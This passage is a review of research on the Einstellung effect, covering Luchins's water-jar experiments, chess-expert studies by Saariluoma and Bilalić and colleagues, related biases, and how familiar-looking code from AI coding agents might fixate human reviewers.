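# The Einstellung effect in chess experts, problem solvers and programmers

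## What the Einstellung effect is and how it is tested

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one. *Einstellung* is German for "attitude", and psychologists writing in English often say "set" instead. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins first demonstrated the effect experimentally in 1942, using puzzles about measuring water with jars. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) lists later demonstrations among chess players and in medicine, and adds one with scrambled words.

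The habit behind the Einstellung effect is usually a good one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of a cook who has found a way to peel garlic that works, and so has no reason to try several others for every new clove. But suppose the cook has forty cloves to peel, and a much quicker way would be obvious to anyone who didn't already have a method. If the cook keeps peeling them one at a time, and would have found the quicker way if they hadn't known the old one, that is the Einstellung effect. People often use slow methods for other reasons, so the experiments have to rule those out.

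The cook's readiness to reach for the usual method is a mental set. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, in *Investigating the effect of Mental Set on Insight Problem Solving*, define it as the tendency to solve certain problems in a fixed way because of previous solutions to similar ones. A set can form within minutes, through a run of similar puzzles, or over years of work in a field, and *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* (2018) distinguishes short-term from long-term mental sets. Researchers use the term loosely, and Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, note that "mental set" is now the more common name for the Einstellung effect itself. Distinguishing the two is useful because a mental set does no harm unless it makes someone miss a better solution. "Fixation" is the general term for being stuck on one idea, whatever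 the cause.

Most explanations of the effect use the term "schema", which means a stored pattern of knowledge that a familiar situation activates and that then guides attention. The cook's schema for garlic includes the knife, the board and the order of the movements.

### The logic of a test

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar method keeps someone from finding a shorter one. A person who uses the longer method may have been unable to find the shorter one anyway, or may have stopped looking once they had an answer that worked. Their answer looks the same in all three cases, so it can't show on its own whether the effect occurred.

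Luchins's puzzles make the effect easy to see because the arithmetic is simple. The solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, and must measure out a target amount by filling and pouring. In the practice problems only a long method works: fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. The test problems look much the same. The table shows one problem of each kind, from the full set that Sovansky and Ohlsson reprint, and what each method yields.

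| Kind of problem | Jars A, B, C | Target | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Two-solution | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One-solution | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

A two-solution problem, which Luchins called the "critical" problem, can be solved by both the familiar method and a better one. The Einstellung effect can keep people from finding the better method. When old habits interfere with a new task, performance usually suffers visibly, and the person can correct it. But in a two-solution problem the old method produces a right answer, so, as Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet point out in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), the person has no reason to suspect that a better method exists.

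That same feature makes the two-solution problem weak evidence on its own. In 1990 the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma gave chess players positions that they could win by a well-known sequence of moves or by a shorter, less familiar one. In one of the experiments, most of the players missed the shorter win. Bilalić and colleagues object that this experiment had no follow-up position without the well-known sequence. Without that follow-up, it is impossible to tell whether the familiar win distracted the players or they simply did not know the pattern of the shorter one.

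Bilalić and colleagues also object to Saariluoma's instructions, which asked for a checkmate as fast as possible and so gave players little reason to keep looking once they had found one. Settling for a good-enough answer under time pressure is sensible, so an experimenter who wants to observe blocked thinking has to make it clear that good enough will not do. In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues therefore asked for the shortest win and set no time limit.

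Saariluoma's experiment lacks a one-solution problem, which resembles the others except that the familiar method fails and only the other method works. Luchins called this the "extinction" problem. Researchers have used it in two ways that are easy to confuse, because opposite results count as evidence of the effect.

The key result of the water-jar experiments is that people who have practised the long method declare a problem impossible when it can only be solved by a single subtraction. They don't see the alternative even though the old method no longer works.

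In chess experiments, players see a position that contains both a familiar win and a shorter one. If a player misses the shorter win, the experimenter moves one piece so that the familiar win no longer works. A player who then finds the shorter win already had the necessary knowledge, so the simplest remaining explanation for the earlier miss is the presence of the familiar solution. If the player fails again, the experimenter learns only that the position was too hard.

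Failure on a water-jar problem is weak evidence of the Einstellung effect unless the problem is otherwise easy. Researchers check this with a control group, people who attempt the test problems without having practised the long method. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, included such a group among their American undergraduates, and 95% of the group solved the one-solution problem. The difficulty of the subtraction is therefore unlikely to explain why practised solvers fail.

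Only 76% of the same students used the short method on both of the first two problems that had two solutions. The other 24% used it on at most one, although they had practised nothing that could have blocked them. Counting every long answer from practised solvers as an Einstellung effect would therefore overstate the effect, so the proper measure is the difference between the groups.

Descriptions of Luchins's experiments disagree about what the control group did before the one-solution problem. *Inflexibility of Experts* says the controls started with the two-solution problems. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a later review by the same three psychologists, says they received only the one-solution problem. The difference matters because people who start with two-solution problems mostly solve them the short way, so they have just practised the method that the one-solution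 problem requires. (The students in Crooks and McNeil's control group had the same advantage.) Controls who see only the one-solution problem show more clearly how hard it is. Luchins's gap between practised and unpractised solvers was so wide that the difference in procedure probably changes little, but with a smaller gap it could.

The effect is harder to test in experts. An experimenter can withhold five water-jar problems from half of a class, but cannot find a strong chess player who has never learned the standard checkmates. Beginners who haven't learned them make a poor comparison because they also lack nearly everything else a strong player knows. Experimenters can instead remove the familiar solution from the problem. One group of experts sees the two-solution position, and another, equally strong group sees a version without the familiar solution. Experimenters can check that the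 groups are equally strong by comparing tournament players' Elo ratings, which a chess federation computes from their results against other rated players. Using this design, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that a familiar win could keep even masters from finding a better one.

### Related effects

Several other biases resemble the Einstellung effect closely enough that writers sometimes run them together.

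Functional fixedness concerns the use of objects. In the standard example, the psychologist Karl Duncker's candle problem, people who must fix a candle to a wall see a box as a container and overlook that it could serve as a shelf. Prior knowledge gets in the way in both effects, but in functional fixedness the obstacle is an object's usual function, while in the Einstellung effect it is a method or solution that already works. The term functional fixedness has recently appeared in AI research. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) apply it to people who use a chatbot only in the ways they learned from using search engines and voice assistants.

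Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. It concerns beliefs, whereas the Einstellung effect concerns solutions, which can be better or worse rather than true or false. Bilalić and McLeod call many such biases variations of the Einstellung effect, but it is only a hypothesis that they share a mechanism. The 2010 review is more cautious and leaves that question to future work.

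Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's wrong suggestion without checking it, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine gave no alert. People make these errors because they trust the source, and the advice need not look familiar. A doctor who follows a strange recommendation because a computer made it shows automation bias. If the doctor settles on the usual diagnosis because it came to mind first, and so misses a better one, that is much closer to the Einstellung effect.

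### A missed better solution and a missed flaw

In a two-solution problem, the familiar solution is correct. The long method delivers 20 units of water, and the well-known checkmate wins the game, so the solver misses only a shorter solution. Accepting a wrong solution is a different kind of failure, but the two are easy to confuse because in both a person settles too early on something familiar.

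Some definitions cover both inefficient strategies, which still lead to the answer, and ineffective ones, which do not. Crooks and McNeil, for example, describe the Einstellung phenomenon as a tendency to keep using practised strategies after they "cease to be efficient or effective". Someone who keeps trusting an ineffective strategy has overlooked a flaw.

People may be more likely to notice a flaw in a working solution than to find a better one. Finding a better solution requires thinking of something new, and nothing in the working solution prompts the search. A flaw is already present in the solution and often has noticeable consequences, such as a wrong total or a lost piece. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) compared the two cases directly in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. Of their 17 experts, 8 chose the familiar move when it was good but second-best,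 and none chose it when it was a blunder. The comparison used only one position where the familiar move was good and three where it was a blunder, and a strong player can expose a chess blunder by looking a few moves ahead. Even so, the result suggests that evidence of missed improvements should not be treated as evidence of missed mistakes.

Most of the classic experiments test only whether solvers miss an improvement on the familiar method. The one-solution problem is the closest to an exception, because the familiar method fails on it, and a solver who writes that method down anyway has missed a flaw. But Crooks and McNeil, for instance, scored answers to that problem only as correct or incorrect. Their score doesn't distinguish a student who never noticed that the long method gives 42 instead of 25 from one who noticed at once but couldn't think of another method.

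Bilalić and McLeod report that radiologists who examine chest x-rays often fix on the first abnormality they find and overlook further signs of illness, although they see those signs right away when nothing else is on the image. The chess experiments make the same comparison, with the distracting item present and then absent. The radiologist's omission, however, is an error in the reading itself, and the missed sign is possibly a cancer. So a first idea may hide flaws as well as improvements, at least when the flaw is not obvious.

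The distinction matters a good deal in software. Programmers, like chess players, rely on familiar patterns. Researchers call these programming plans, which are stock fragments of code for common purposes, such as a loop that keeps a running total. Until recently, the person who judged such code had usually written it or knew a colleague who had. Now it may come from a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little supervision. The human then acts more as a reviewer, who checks the agent's code or plan before anyone uses it.

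A reviewer starts with a complete solution, which may look like many others they have seen. The question is whether such conventional code or plans can fixate the reviewer, as a well-known checkmate can fixate a chess player. If so, the reviewer may miss a better design that they would have thought of had they not seen the agent's version first, or may find errors harder to spot because the solution looks familiar. The hardest errors to catch are silent flaws, which produce no failed test, crash or other signal during the review. For example, a loop that keeps a running total in the usual way but skips the last item can be a silent flaw if no test depends on that item.

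## The water-jar experiments

Luchins's water-jar experiments were the first published evidence that a familiar solution can block a better one, but the design was older. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, traces it to unpublished experiments that Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. The experimenters trained people to solve one type of problem in a fixed way, then gave them a test problem with an obvious, simple answer. The trained people usually overlooked that answer, while an untrained control group tended to find it. Luchins adapted the design into arithmetic problems that schoolchildren could do and tested thousands of people with them.

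### The task in numbers

A session opens with a two-jar warm-up, followed by five practice problems with three jars. In the first, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills jar B, pours off 21 units to leave 106, then pours off 3 twice to leave 100. The other four problems use different numbers, but the same formula, B − A − 2C, solves them all, so a solver who notices it can reuse it without working out each problem afresh.

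The next two problems also have a short solution. In one, the jars hold 15, 39 and 3, and the target is 18. The recipe still works, because 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18. But 15 + 3 is also 18, so the solver could just empty the two small jars into the big one.

The one-solution problem comes next, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. Only A − C works, because the long method leaves 17 units too many. Both methods solve the last two problems, which show whether people return to the long method after it has failed.

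The size of jar B determines whether both methods work. For the long method to give the same amount as A − C, B must hold 2A + C. To match A + C, B must hold 2A + 3C, as in the example above, where 2 × 15 + 3 × 3 = 39. In the one-solution problem, both methods would have worked if jar B had held 59 units. Luchins made it 76, so the long method leaves 17 units too many. The short method doesn't use jar B, so to find it a solver has to ignore the jar that was used first in every practice problem.

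The fourth practice problem can be solved without the long method, though descriptions of the task suggest that the practice problems require it. The jars hold 9, 42 and 6, and the target is 21. Sovansky and Ohlsson list only the long formula, which takes four measures, but 9 + 6 + 6 also gives 21 and takes three.

### How many people keep to the long method

Bilalić and colleagues report that over 80% of the people who had done the practice problems missed the short method on the first two problems that allowed it. On the one-solution problem, 64% of people who had practised failed, compared with 5% of a control group. The last two figures come from a 1959 book by Luchins and his wife, Edith Luchins. Bilalić and colleagues don't say whether the participants were children, students or other adults.

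That gap matters because Luchins tested so many kinds of people. Chance (1973) notes in *Increasing Resistance to the Negative Effects of Set* that Luchins found the effect in both sexes and at various ages and levels of education. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to one group, but the percentage could differ between groups. Shulman does give the sample for one of Luchins's figures, reporting that college freshmen used the long method in 77% of their answers to the first two two-solution problems. This is compatible with the "over 80%" figure because the 77% is a share of answers and the "over 80%" is a share of people.

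More recent studies have matched Luchins's results for the control group but not for the practised group. Crooks and McNeil found that 5% of unpractised students failed the one-solution problem, the same as in the Luchinses' figures. But all of their students who had done five practice problems solved it, though there were only about eleven of them. Sovansky and Ohlsson gave Luchins's original series to 67 undergraduates and reported results for those with the highest and lowest working memory capacity (the amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once). About 36% of the students in those two groups combined failed the problem.

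The same handful of practice problems has produced failure rates of 64%, 36% and zero, and it isn't clear why they differ. Shulman describes Luchins's subjects as working in groups, while Crooks and McNeil had their students sit alone in cubicles, and they turned away anyone who had heard of the puzzle. The 64% is best read as the rate among some of Luchins's subjects, not as the rate to expect from people in general.

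### What more practice does

Luchins held that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first, but he gave no systematic evidence. Crooks and McNeil tested the claim by randomly assigning 81 undergraduates to solve 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, then giving everyone the same five test problems. The table shows how long the students took over their last practice problem, how many used the short method on both of the first two test problems, and how many solved the one-solution problem.

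| Practice problems | Seconds on the last one | Short method on both two-solution problems | Solved the one-solution problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 32 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 41 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 26 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 22 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 18 | 7% | 43% |

Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong. They scored each student out of five, giving a point for every short solution and a point for solving the one-solution problem. Scores fell in a roughly straight line as practice increased.

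The straight line behind their conclusion includes students who had no practice, but Luchins's claim was about practice beyond the first problem. Without those students, the trend on the two-solution problems is much less clear. The percentages imply groups of only 9 to 16 students. Of the 20 students with one or five practice problems, 5 used the short method both times, compared with 3 of the 40 with ten or more. That may be a real decline, but most of it would disappear if a couple of students had behaved differently. The big drop comes between no practice and a single problem, much as Luchins said.

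On the one-solution problem, more practice clearly went with more failure, so Luchins's claim doesn't hold here. Of the 30 students with one, five or ten practice problems, 29 solved it, compared with only 18 of the 30 with twenty or forty. One practice problem was almost enough to make students overlook a shortcut, but it took many more before a sizeable share of them got stuck when the long method stopped working.

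Tiredness could be part of the explanation. Forty problems take something like a quarter of an hour, and Crooks and McNeil had no group that spent the same time on unrelated arithmetic. Against this, the students in the forty-problem group got 98% of their practice problems right and were still speeding up at the end, which doesn't look like exhaustion. (It could still be boredom.)

Their experiment also tested a theory that practice makes people less flexible only up to a point. According to the theory, a method needs little attention once it has become automatic, which leaves the solver attention to consider whether the method is any good. Flexibility should therefore fall and then rise again with practice. Crooks and McNeil found no such rise, at least up to forty problems.

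### Which strategies lead to a set

Two people can solve all five practice problems and learn different things from them. One may notice the formula and apply it from then on, while the other looks at each problem afresh and repeatedly picks whatever brings the water closest to the target. In *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, Winter and Ohlsson (2018) identified people's strategies on the task and found more mental set among those who used specific, step-by-step procedures than among those who used general rules of thumb.

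The arithmetic makes this plausible. In the one-solution problem the target is 25 units, and the jar closest to that size holds 28. Someone who starts with that jar has 3 units too many and can pour them into the 3-unit jar, whereas someone who starts from the formula begins by filling the 76-unit jar.

General rules can fail where a remembered formula works. Sovansky and Ohlsson wrote a computer program that first tries to reuse a remembered solution, then tries to close the gap to the target step by step, and finally guesses within limits. One version could remember five steps and the other three. The long method takes four steps, so the three-step version could not store all of it. That version always found the short solutions when they existed, but it failed the fifth practice problem in all ten runs and the third in nine. The five-step version solved most of the practice problems and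 then used the long method on 90% of the first two-solution problems. A formula is more reliable than a rule of thumb while the problems stay the same, which is presumably why people form one.

The students showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Those with greater working memory capacity used the short method somewhat less often, with a correlation of −0.28. The program solved the one-solution problem in every run with either memory, but more than a third of the students in the two groups never solved it. When a remembered solution fails, the program immediately drops it and tries something else.

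All this evidence is correlational. Winter and Ohlsson did not assign people to strategies, so whatever leads people to look for a formula may also make them slow to give it up.

### The dispute over rigid personalities

By 1950 psychologists were also using the water-jar task as a possible measure of how rigid a person is in general, because people differ in how long they keep using the long method. Milton Rokeach had reported in 1948 that more ethnocentric people, who favour their own group over others, had more trouble giving up the long method. If he was right, the task could also reveal something about prejudice.

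Some results supported the idea. Shulman describes a 1950 study by Meer and Gebhard in which the only people who failed the one-solution problem were from a group the researchers had classed as insecure. But other studies in Shulman's review show that experimenters could easily change people's scores. Robert Harris put people under stress by treating them abusively, giving them a problem with no solution, or telling them that a personality test had revealed "strong, unconscious, neurotic tendencies". They took longer to solve the one-solution problem. Emory Cowen found more rigid behaviour in people who had received bad news about their personalities than in people who expected bad news but received praise. Rokeach himself found more rigid behaviour when he gave people less time to think.

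A measure of personality shouldn't depend this much on how the experimenter behaves. Stress may bring out a trait that is already there, but then a score means little unless everyone takes the test under the same pressure, and different experimenters applied very different amounts.

Pressure also affected the link with prejudice. *The Authoritarian Personality I*, a review of research on authoritarian attitudes, describes a 1953 study in which Brown found that the correlation depended on ego-involvement, roughly whether people felt that their own worth was at stake. Rokeach's subjects had been in an anxious, competitive situation. The review also describes a 1957 study by Jackson, Messick and Solley, in which people who were rigid on the jars tended to score high on both the F scale, a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes, and a reversed version of it. Someone who agrees with a statement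 and also with its opposite is probably just inclined to agree, so rigidity on the jars may have been related to that inclination and not to authoritarianism.

Researchers also had to decide which answer to score. Harris's stressed subjects were slower on the one-solution problem but gave no more long answers than the others on the two-solution problem. Decades later, Crooks and McNeil found a similar split, in which a single practice problem changed students' answers to one kind of problem but not the other. If both kinds measured the same rigidity, stress and practice should affect them more alike. The long answer also does little to distinguish individuals when four people in five give it.

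Eugene Levitt reviewed the water-jar test in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1956 and was not persuaded that it measured rigidity. His doubts did not undermine Luchins's own explanation because, as Shulman reports, Luchins attributed the effect to special factors in the situation and not to a general tendency of the person. The later finding about working memory is another problem for using the test to measure rigidity, since it would rate some of the students with the best memories as more rigid for using a formula they could remember.

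### What the jars cannot settle

Shulman raised a simpler objection in 1951. Someone who knows the long method can finish a two-solution problem in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut would probably take longer. Crooks and McNeil even told their students to work as quickly as possible. Five problems in a row with the same solution also suggest that the experimenter wants that solution. On this reading, nothing blocks the short method, and people have no reason to look for it. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of Luchins's subjects found the short method once he had told them "Don't be blind". In *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect* (2022), Binz and Schulz model the effect as a sensible way to save mental effort.

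The objection has merit, but it can't fully explain the effect. In 1950, Luchins and Luchins tried the task with real jars and real liquid, so every extra step required more pouring, and the set hardly weakened. They attributed this to people's existing attitudes to arithmetic. Shulman saw something similar in rats. Ten rats learned to take a short, direct path to food. Shulman then used a harness to make each one run a long zigzag path about fifty times. With the harness off, they still took the long path far more often than they had at the start, although the short one was open, they had used it before, and they were hungry and so had good reason to save steps.

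The one-solution problem is the better answer to Shulman, because persisting with the long method there saves nothing. A person who could have found 28 − 3 without the practice, but can't find it afterwards, has been hindered by learning the formula. However, the usual scoring doesn't show who failed to notice that the long method gives the wrong total. Richard Christie came closer in 1950 by counting how often people tried the long method on this problem. Frustrated people tried it more often, but some of them may have seen at once that it failed.

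The people in these experiments were also beginners. Bilalić and colleagues point out that nobody becomes an expert by solving a few introductory problems, and even Crooks and McNeil's longest practice lasted only minutes. An expert has practised for years on varied problems and knows many methods, whereas the water-jar solver knows one. Crooks and McNeil's data stop at forty problems, so they can't establish that experts, who have solved tens of thousands, must be stuck. The recovery that Crooks and McNeil failed to find could still occur after far more practice than people would do in a laboratory.

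## How much a familiar solution costs chess experts

Chess players have the years of varied practice that water-jar solvers lack, and Elo ratings measure their skill unusually well. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is surprising. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points over a long series of games, and one rated 600 points above should take about 97%.

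Bilalić and colleagues describe the rating scale as having a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 200. They put average players, rated 1400 to 1600, in Class C. Class B starts at 1600, Class A at 1800, Candidate Master at 2000, Master at 2200, International Master at 2400 and Grand Master at 2500. A typical Candidate Master is about three standard deviations above the mean, and an average player has almost no chance of beating one.

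Several of the experiments rely on the smothered mate, a winning pattern that strong players learn as children and rarely forget. A player wins by checkmate, attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. In a smothered mate, the king's own pieces block its way out, and a knight, which can jump over other pieces, attacks it. To set this up, the attacker gives up the queen, the most powerful piece, to draw an enemy piece onto the king's last free square.

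### Saariluoma's experiments

Saariluoma copied the design of the water-jar experiments using chess positions. Twelve players solved four positions by smothered mate, then saw a fifth that contained the smothered mate and two shorter wins. Ten of the twelve missed both shorter wins. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter wins, the other half practised the other, and everyone returned to the fifth position. Both groups now used the shorter win they had practised and overlooked the alternative, so a few practice positions had replaced one mental set with another.

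In a further experiment, two groups of six players, matched for strength, worked on a wider range of positions. One group's positions contained a familiar solution and a better one. This group gave the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. For the other group, Saariluoma put one piece on a different square so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and the success rate was 69%.

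Bilalić and colleagues object that Saariluoma used no one-solution problem. This is fair for the smothered-mate experiment but seems too harsh for the other experiment, because the second group's positions served as one-solution problems, even though different players solved them. But with only six players in a group, chance differences in what the players knew could explain some of the gap between 11% and 69%.

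The players were also fairly weak for a study of experts, with only three rated above 2100. The two who did not show the effect in the smothered-mate experiment were a master and a Grand Master, which hints that the best players might be less susceptible, but two people are too few to conclude much from.

### A five-move mate against a three-move mate

For their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited 34 players, from Candidate Masters to Grand Masters, at chess clubs in Oxford, Tuzla and Sarajevo and at the 2003 Bosnian team championship. The players already knew the smothered mate, so they needed no practice problems. They saw a position with two wins and thought aloud while they looked for the shorter one.

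Both wins start with the same move, a queen check that drives the king into the corner. White can then bring in the knight, sacrifice the queen and give a smothered mate on the fifth move, or bring the queen close to the king on the second move and give mate on the third. Players who missed the three-move win then saw a one-solution version, in which a black bishop stood on a different square and could capture the attacking knight. Another 24 players, from Classes A to C, saw only the one-solution version.

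| Group | Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 6 | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 8 | – | 0% |

All the experts who had missed the three-move mate found it once the smothered mate was gone, so none of them lacked the knowledge. They had a small advantage the second time, because they had just studied a nearly identical position and could guess that they had missed something. But that advantage can hardly explain why the number of Candidate Masters who found the three-move mate rose from 0 to 11, since five of the eight Class A players found it without that help.

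Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then kept looking for a shorter one. Those who didn't find it gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds, although they had unlimited time. The Grand Masters found it in a median of seven seconds. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that motivation can't explain the difference between the groups, since the successful players searched no longer than the others.

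That rules out the idea that Grand Masters succeeded by trying harder, but the others may still have stopped too soon. On the one-solution problem, International Masters needed 23 seconds on average, Masters 44 and Candidate Masters 120. A Candidate Master who gave up after eight seconds had spent a small fraction of the time it took to find the same solution when it was the only one. Some of those two minutes probably went on trying the smothered mate and finding that it failed, and a few slow players may have pulled the average up. Still, part of the measured effect could come from players who stopped once they had a good answer and might have seen the better one if they had kept looking. Recordings of players' gaze are better evidence on whether the familiar idea also steered their search.

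Other strong players overestimated how many would find the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve experts with an average rating of 2231 and asked them what share of each group would find it. They predicted 86% of International Masters (the actual figure was 50%), 74% of Masters (18%) and 59% of Candidate Masters (0%). One said that "no Master would miss" it. But the experts had just seen the answer, and almost any answer looks easier afterwards. Nobody asked them to predict results for the one-solution version, so it isn't clear how much of their error came from underestimating the effect of the familiar solution and how much from hindsight.

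### Measuring the loss

Comparing the experts with weaker players measures the effect of the familiar solution in rating points. With the smothered mate on the board, 50% of International Masters found the shorter win, close to the 63% of Class A players who found it without the smothered mate. The International Masters had an average rating of 2443 and the Class A players 1895, a difference of 548 points, or 2.7 standard deviations. Masters (18%) did about as well as Class B players (13%), who were rated 628 points lower. Candidate Masters and Class C players, who were 623 points apart, both scored zero. Bilalić and colleagues put the overall drop in performance at about three standard deviations.

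The figure is rough, since one more success among the eight Class B players would have doubled that group's score. The match between Candidate Masters and Class C is even weaker evidence, because both groups scored zero and a hard enough position would make any two groups look equal. The loss also applies to only one kind of problem, and a Master who misses a shorter mate does not play like a club player in other respects.

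A simpler estimate relies on every expert in the experiment being stronger than the Class A players. With no smothered mate available, 63% of Class A players found the three-move mate, so at least that share of Candidate Masters should have found it too. With the smothered mate available, none of the eleven Candidate Masters did. By the same reasoning, the familiar win lowered the share of Masters who found the three-move mate by at least 45 percentage points and the share of International Masters by at least 13, though with groups this small the drop among International Masters could easily be chance.

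Bilalić and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that relates a player's rating to the odds of success. The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Each 100-point drop in rating divides the odds by 3.67. For a Grand Master rated 2550, they give a probability of .64, so the odds are .64/.36, or 1.78. Dividing by 3.67 gives odds of 0.48 for an International Master rated 2450, which is a probability of about .32. Dividing again gives odds of 0.13 for a Master rated 2350, a probability of .12. A Candidate Master rated 2150 is another 200 points lower, and dividing twice more gives odds of 0.01.

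All six Grand Masters found the shorter mate, yet the model's predicted probability for them is only .64. Its other probabilities are mostly low as well. Across all 34 players they add up to about seven successes, while eleven players succeeded. A smooth curve fitted to a few dozen people normally misses some results, but a logistic regression normally reproduces the total number of successes in its own data. Rounding is a likely cause of the discrepancy. The published coefficient is .013 per rating point, and a small rounding error becomes large when multiplied by a rating of 2500. If the unrounded value were .0133, the Grand Masters' probability would be nearer .79.

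The raw counts are therefore the better guide. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 54% upwards, so they don't prove that Grand Masters are immune. The trend across the groups is much harder to attribute to chance.

### More ordinary positions

The shorter mate in that position may have been unusually hard to see because the smothered mate is one of the most striking patterns in chess and both wins began with the same move. In their second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues therefore used five positions with more common tactics, three of them from Saariluoma, in which the familiar and better solutions began with different moves. They asked for the best move and allowed five minutes. In one position, the familiar move was a knight check that won some material. The better move gave up the queen for a pawn and forced checkmate two moves later.

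The experts were 36 new players in three groups of twelve. The same 24 weaker players as before tried the versions without the familiar solution. One position was so easy that every expert solved it. The table shows the share who found the best move in each of the other four.

| Group | Familiar move | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International and Grand Masters | present | 100% | 92% | 75% | 100% | 92% |
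| Masters | present | 67% | 67% | 67% | 75% | 69% |
| Candidate Masters | present | 42% | 33% | 13% | 50% | 35% |
| Class A | removed | 100% | 88% | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| Class B | removed | 63% | 63% | 88% | 50% | 66% |
| Class C | removed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% | 47% |

Again, each group of experts did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who had no familiar solution to distract them. This result is not fully independent of the earlier one, because the same 24 people were the comparison group both times. As before, every expert who had missed a best move found it in the one-solution version. Candidate Masters found 35% of the best moves when the familiar moves were available, while the weaker Class A players found 91% when the familiar moves were removed. The familiar moves must have kept the Candidate Masters from finding more than half of the best moves they could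 otherwise have found.

Skill had a weaker effect here than in the smothered-mate position. A 100-point drop in rating divided the odds of success by 1.82, about half the earlier factor. The same twelve forecasters were again too optimistic, predicting success rates of 97%, 89% and 73% for the three expert groups, though they were nearly right about the strongest group.

In the easy position, which gave no expert trouble, the effect appeared among weaker players. All of them could solve the position without the familiar move, but fewer than half of the Class C players found the best move when the familiar one was available. So a familiar solution blocks people who could find the better one with some effort, whatever their skill level.

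On three of the four harder positions, some players saw the best move at once and never mentioned the one the experimenters had labelled familiar. International and Grand Masters did this in 24 of 36 attempts. For these players, the label was evidently wrong, or at least incomplete. Bilalić and colleagues therefore counted only the attempts in which the best move did not come first. International and Grand Masters still found it in 11 of 12 such attempts, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. Better players were thus more likely to think of the best move first, and more likely to find it later if they had not.

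In position 3, the familiar move loses the game by force, whereas in the other positions it is a slower win. Bilalić and colleagues mention this difference only in a footnote. Nobody saw the best move in position 3 immediately, and every group did at least as badly on it as on any other position. A quarter of the International and Grand Masters missed the best move, as did a third of the Masters and nearly all the Candidate Masters. Any of them who chose the familiar move had failed to see that it loses, as well as missing the better move. In Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, by contrast, none of the experts chose a familiar move that was a blunder. The two results are compatible if the consequences of the move in position 3 were harder to see. One position is too few to be sure, but it is the best sign in these experiments that a familiar idea can keep strong players from noticing a serious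 error.

### A plan that the experts had just rejected

In the earlier experiments, the better solution was always a tactical trick. But most decisions in chess are strategic choices between plans, so Bilalić and colleagues tested those in their third experiment. They recruited twelve specialists in one opening: five Grand Masters, four Masters and three Candidate Masters.

Each player saw three similar positions and had ten minutes for each. In the first, Black's best plan was a well-known pawn advance. In the second, White's bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance bad, and specialists knew this. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square, but a white knight was moved to where it could no longer help against the advance, so the plan worked again.

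Everyone solved the positions they knew. On the last position, four of the five Grand Masters found the right plan and none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the pawn advance but dismissed it because of the misplaced bishop, which had just been a good reason to reject it. The successful players disliked their other options, went back to the advance and worked out that the knight's new position made it work.

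In this experiment, familiar knowledge gave the players a reason to reject a plan, whereas in the others it supplied a solution that worked, so this is a looser example of the Einstellung effect. No control group saw the last position on its own, so the seven players may have failed because they remembered the bishop or because the position was too hard for them. Grand Masters are also better than Masters at judging unfamiliar positions in general, and the experiment can't separate that advantage from a greater resistance to fixation.

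### Does expertise make people rigid?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg argued in 1996 that one drawback of expertise is "increased rigidity". Practice makes a skill fast and effortless, but an effortless response is plausibly hard to stop when the situation requires a different one. People often cite two studies as evidence, one of baseball fans and one of bridge players.

In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 students sets of three words and asked for a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Some sets were designed to mislead people who knew baseball, such as "plate", "broken" and "shot". "Home" goes with "plate" in baseball and also with "broken", but it doesn't go with "shot". The answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so a baseball fan had several seconds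 to settle on "home" before seeing "shot".

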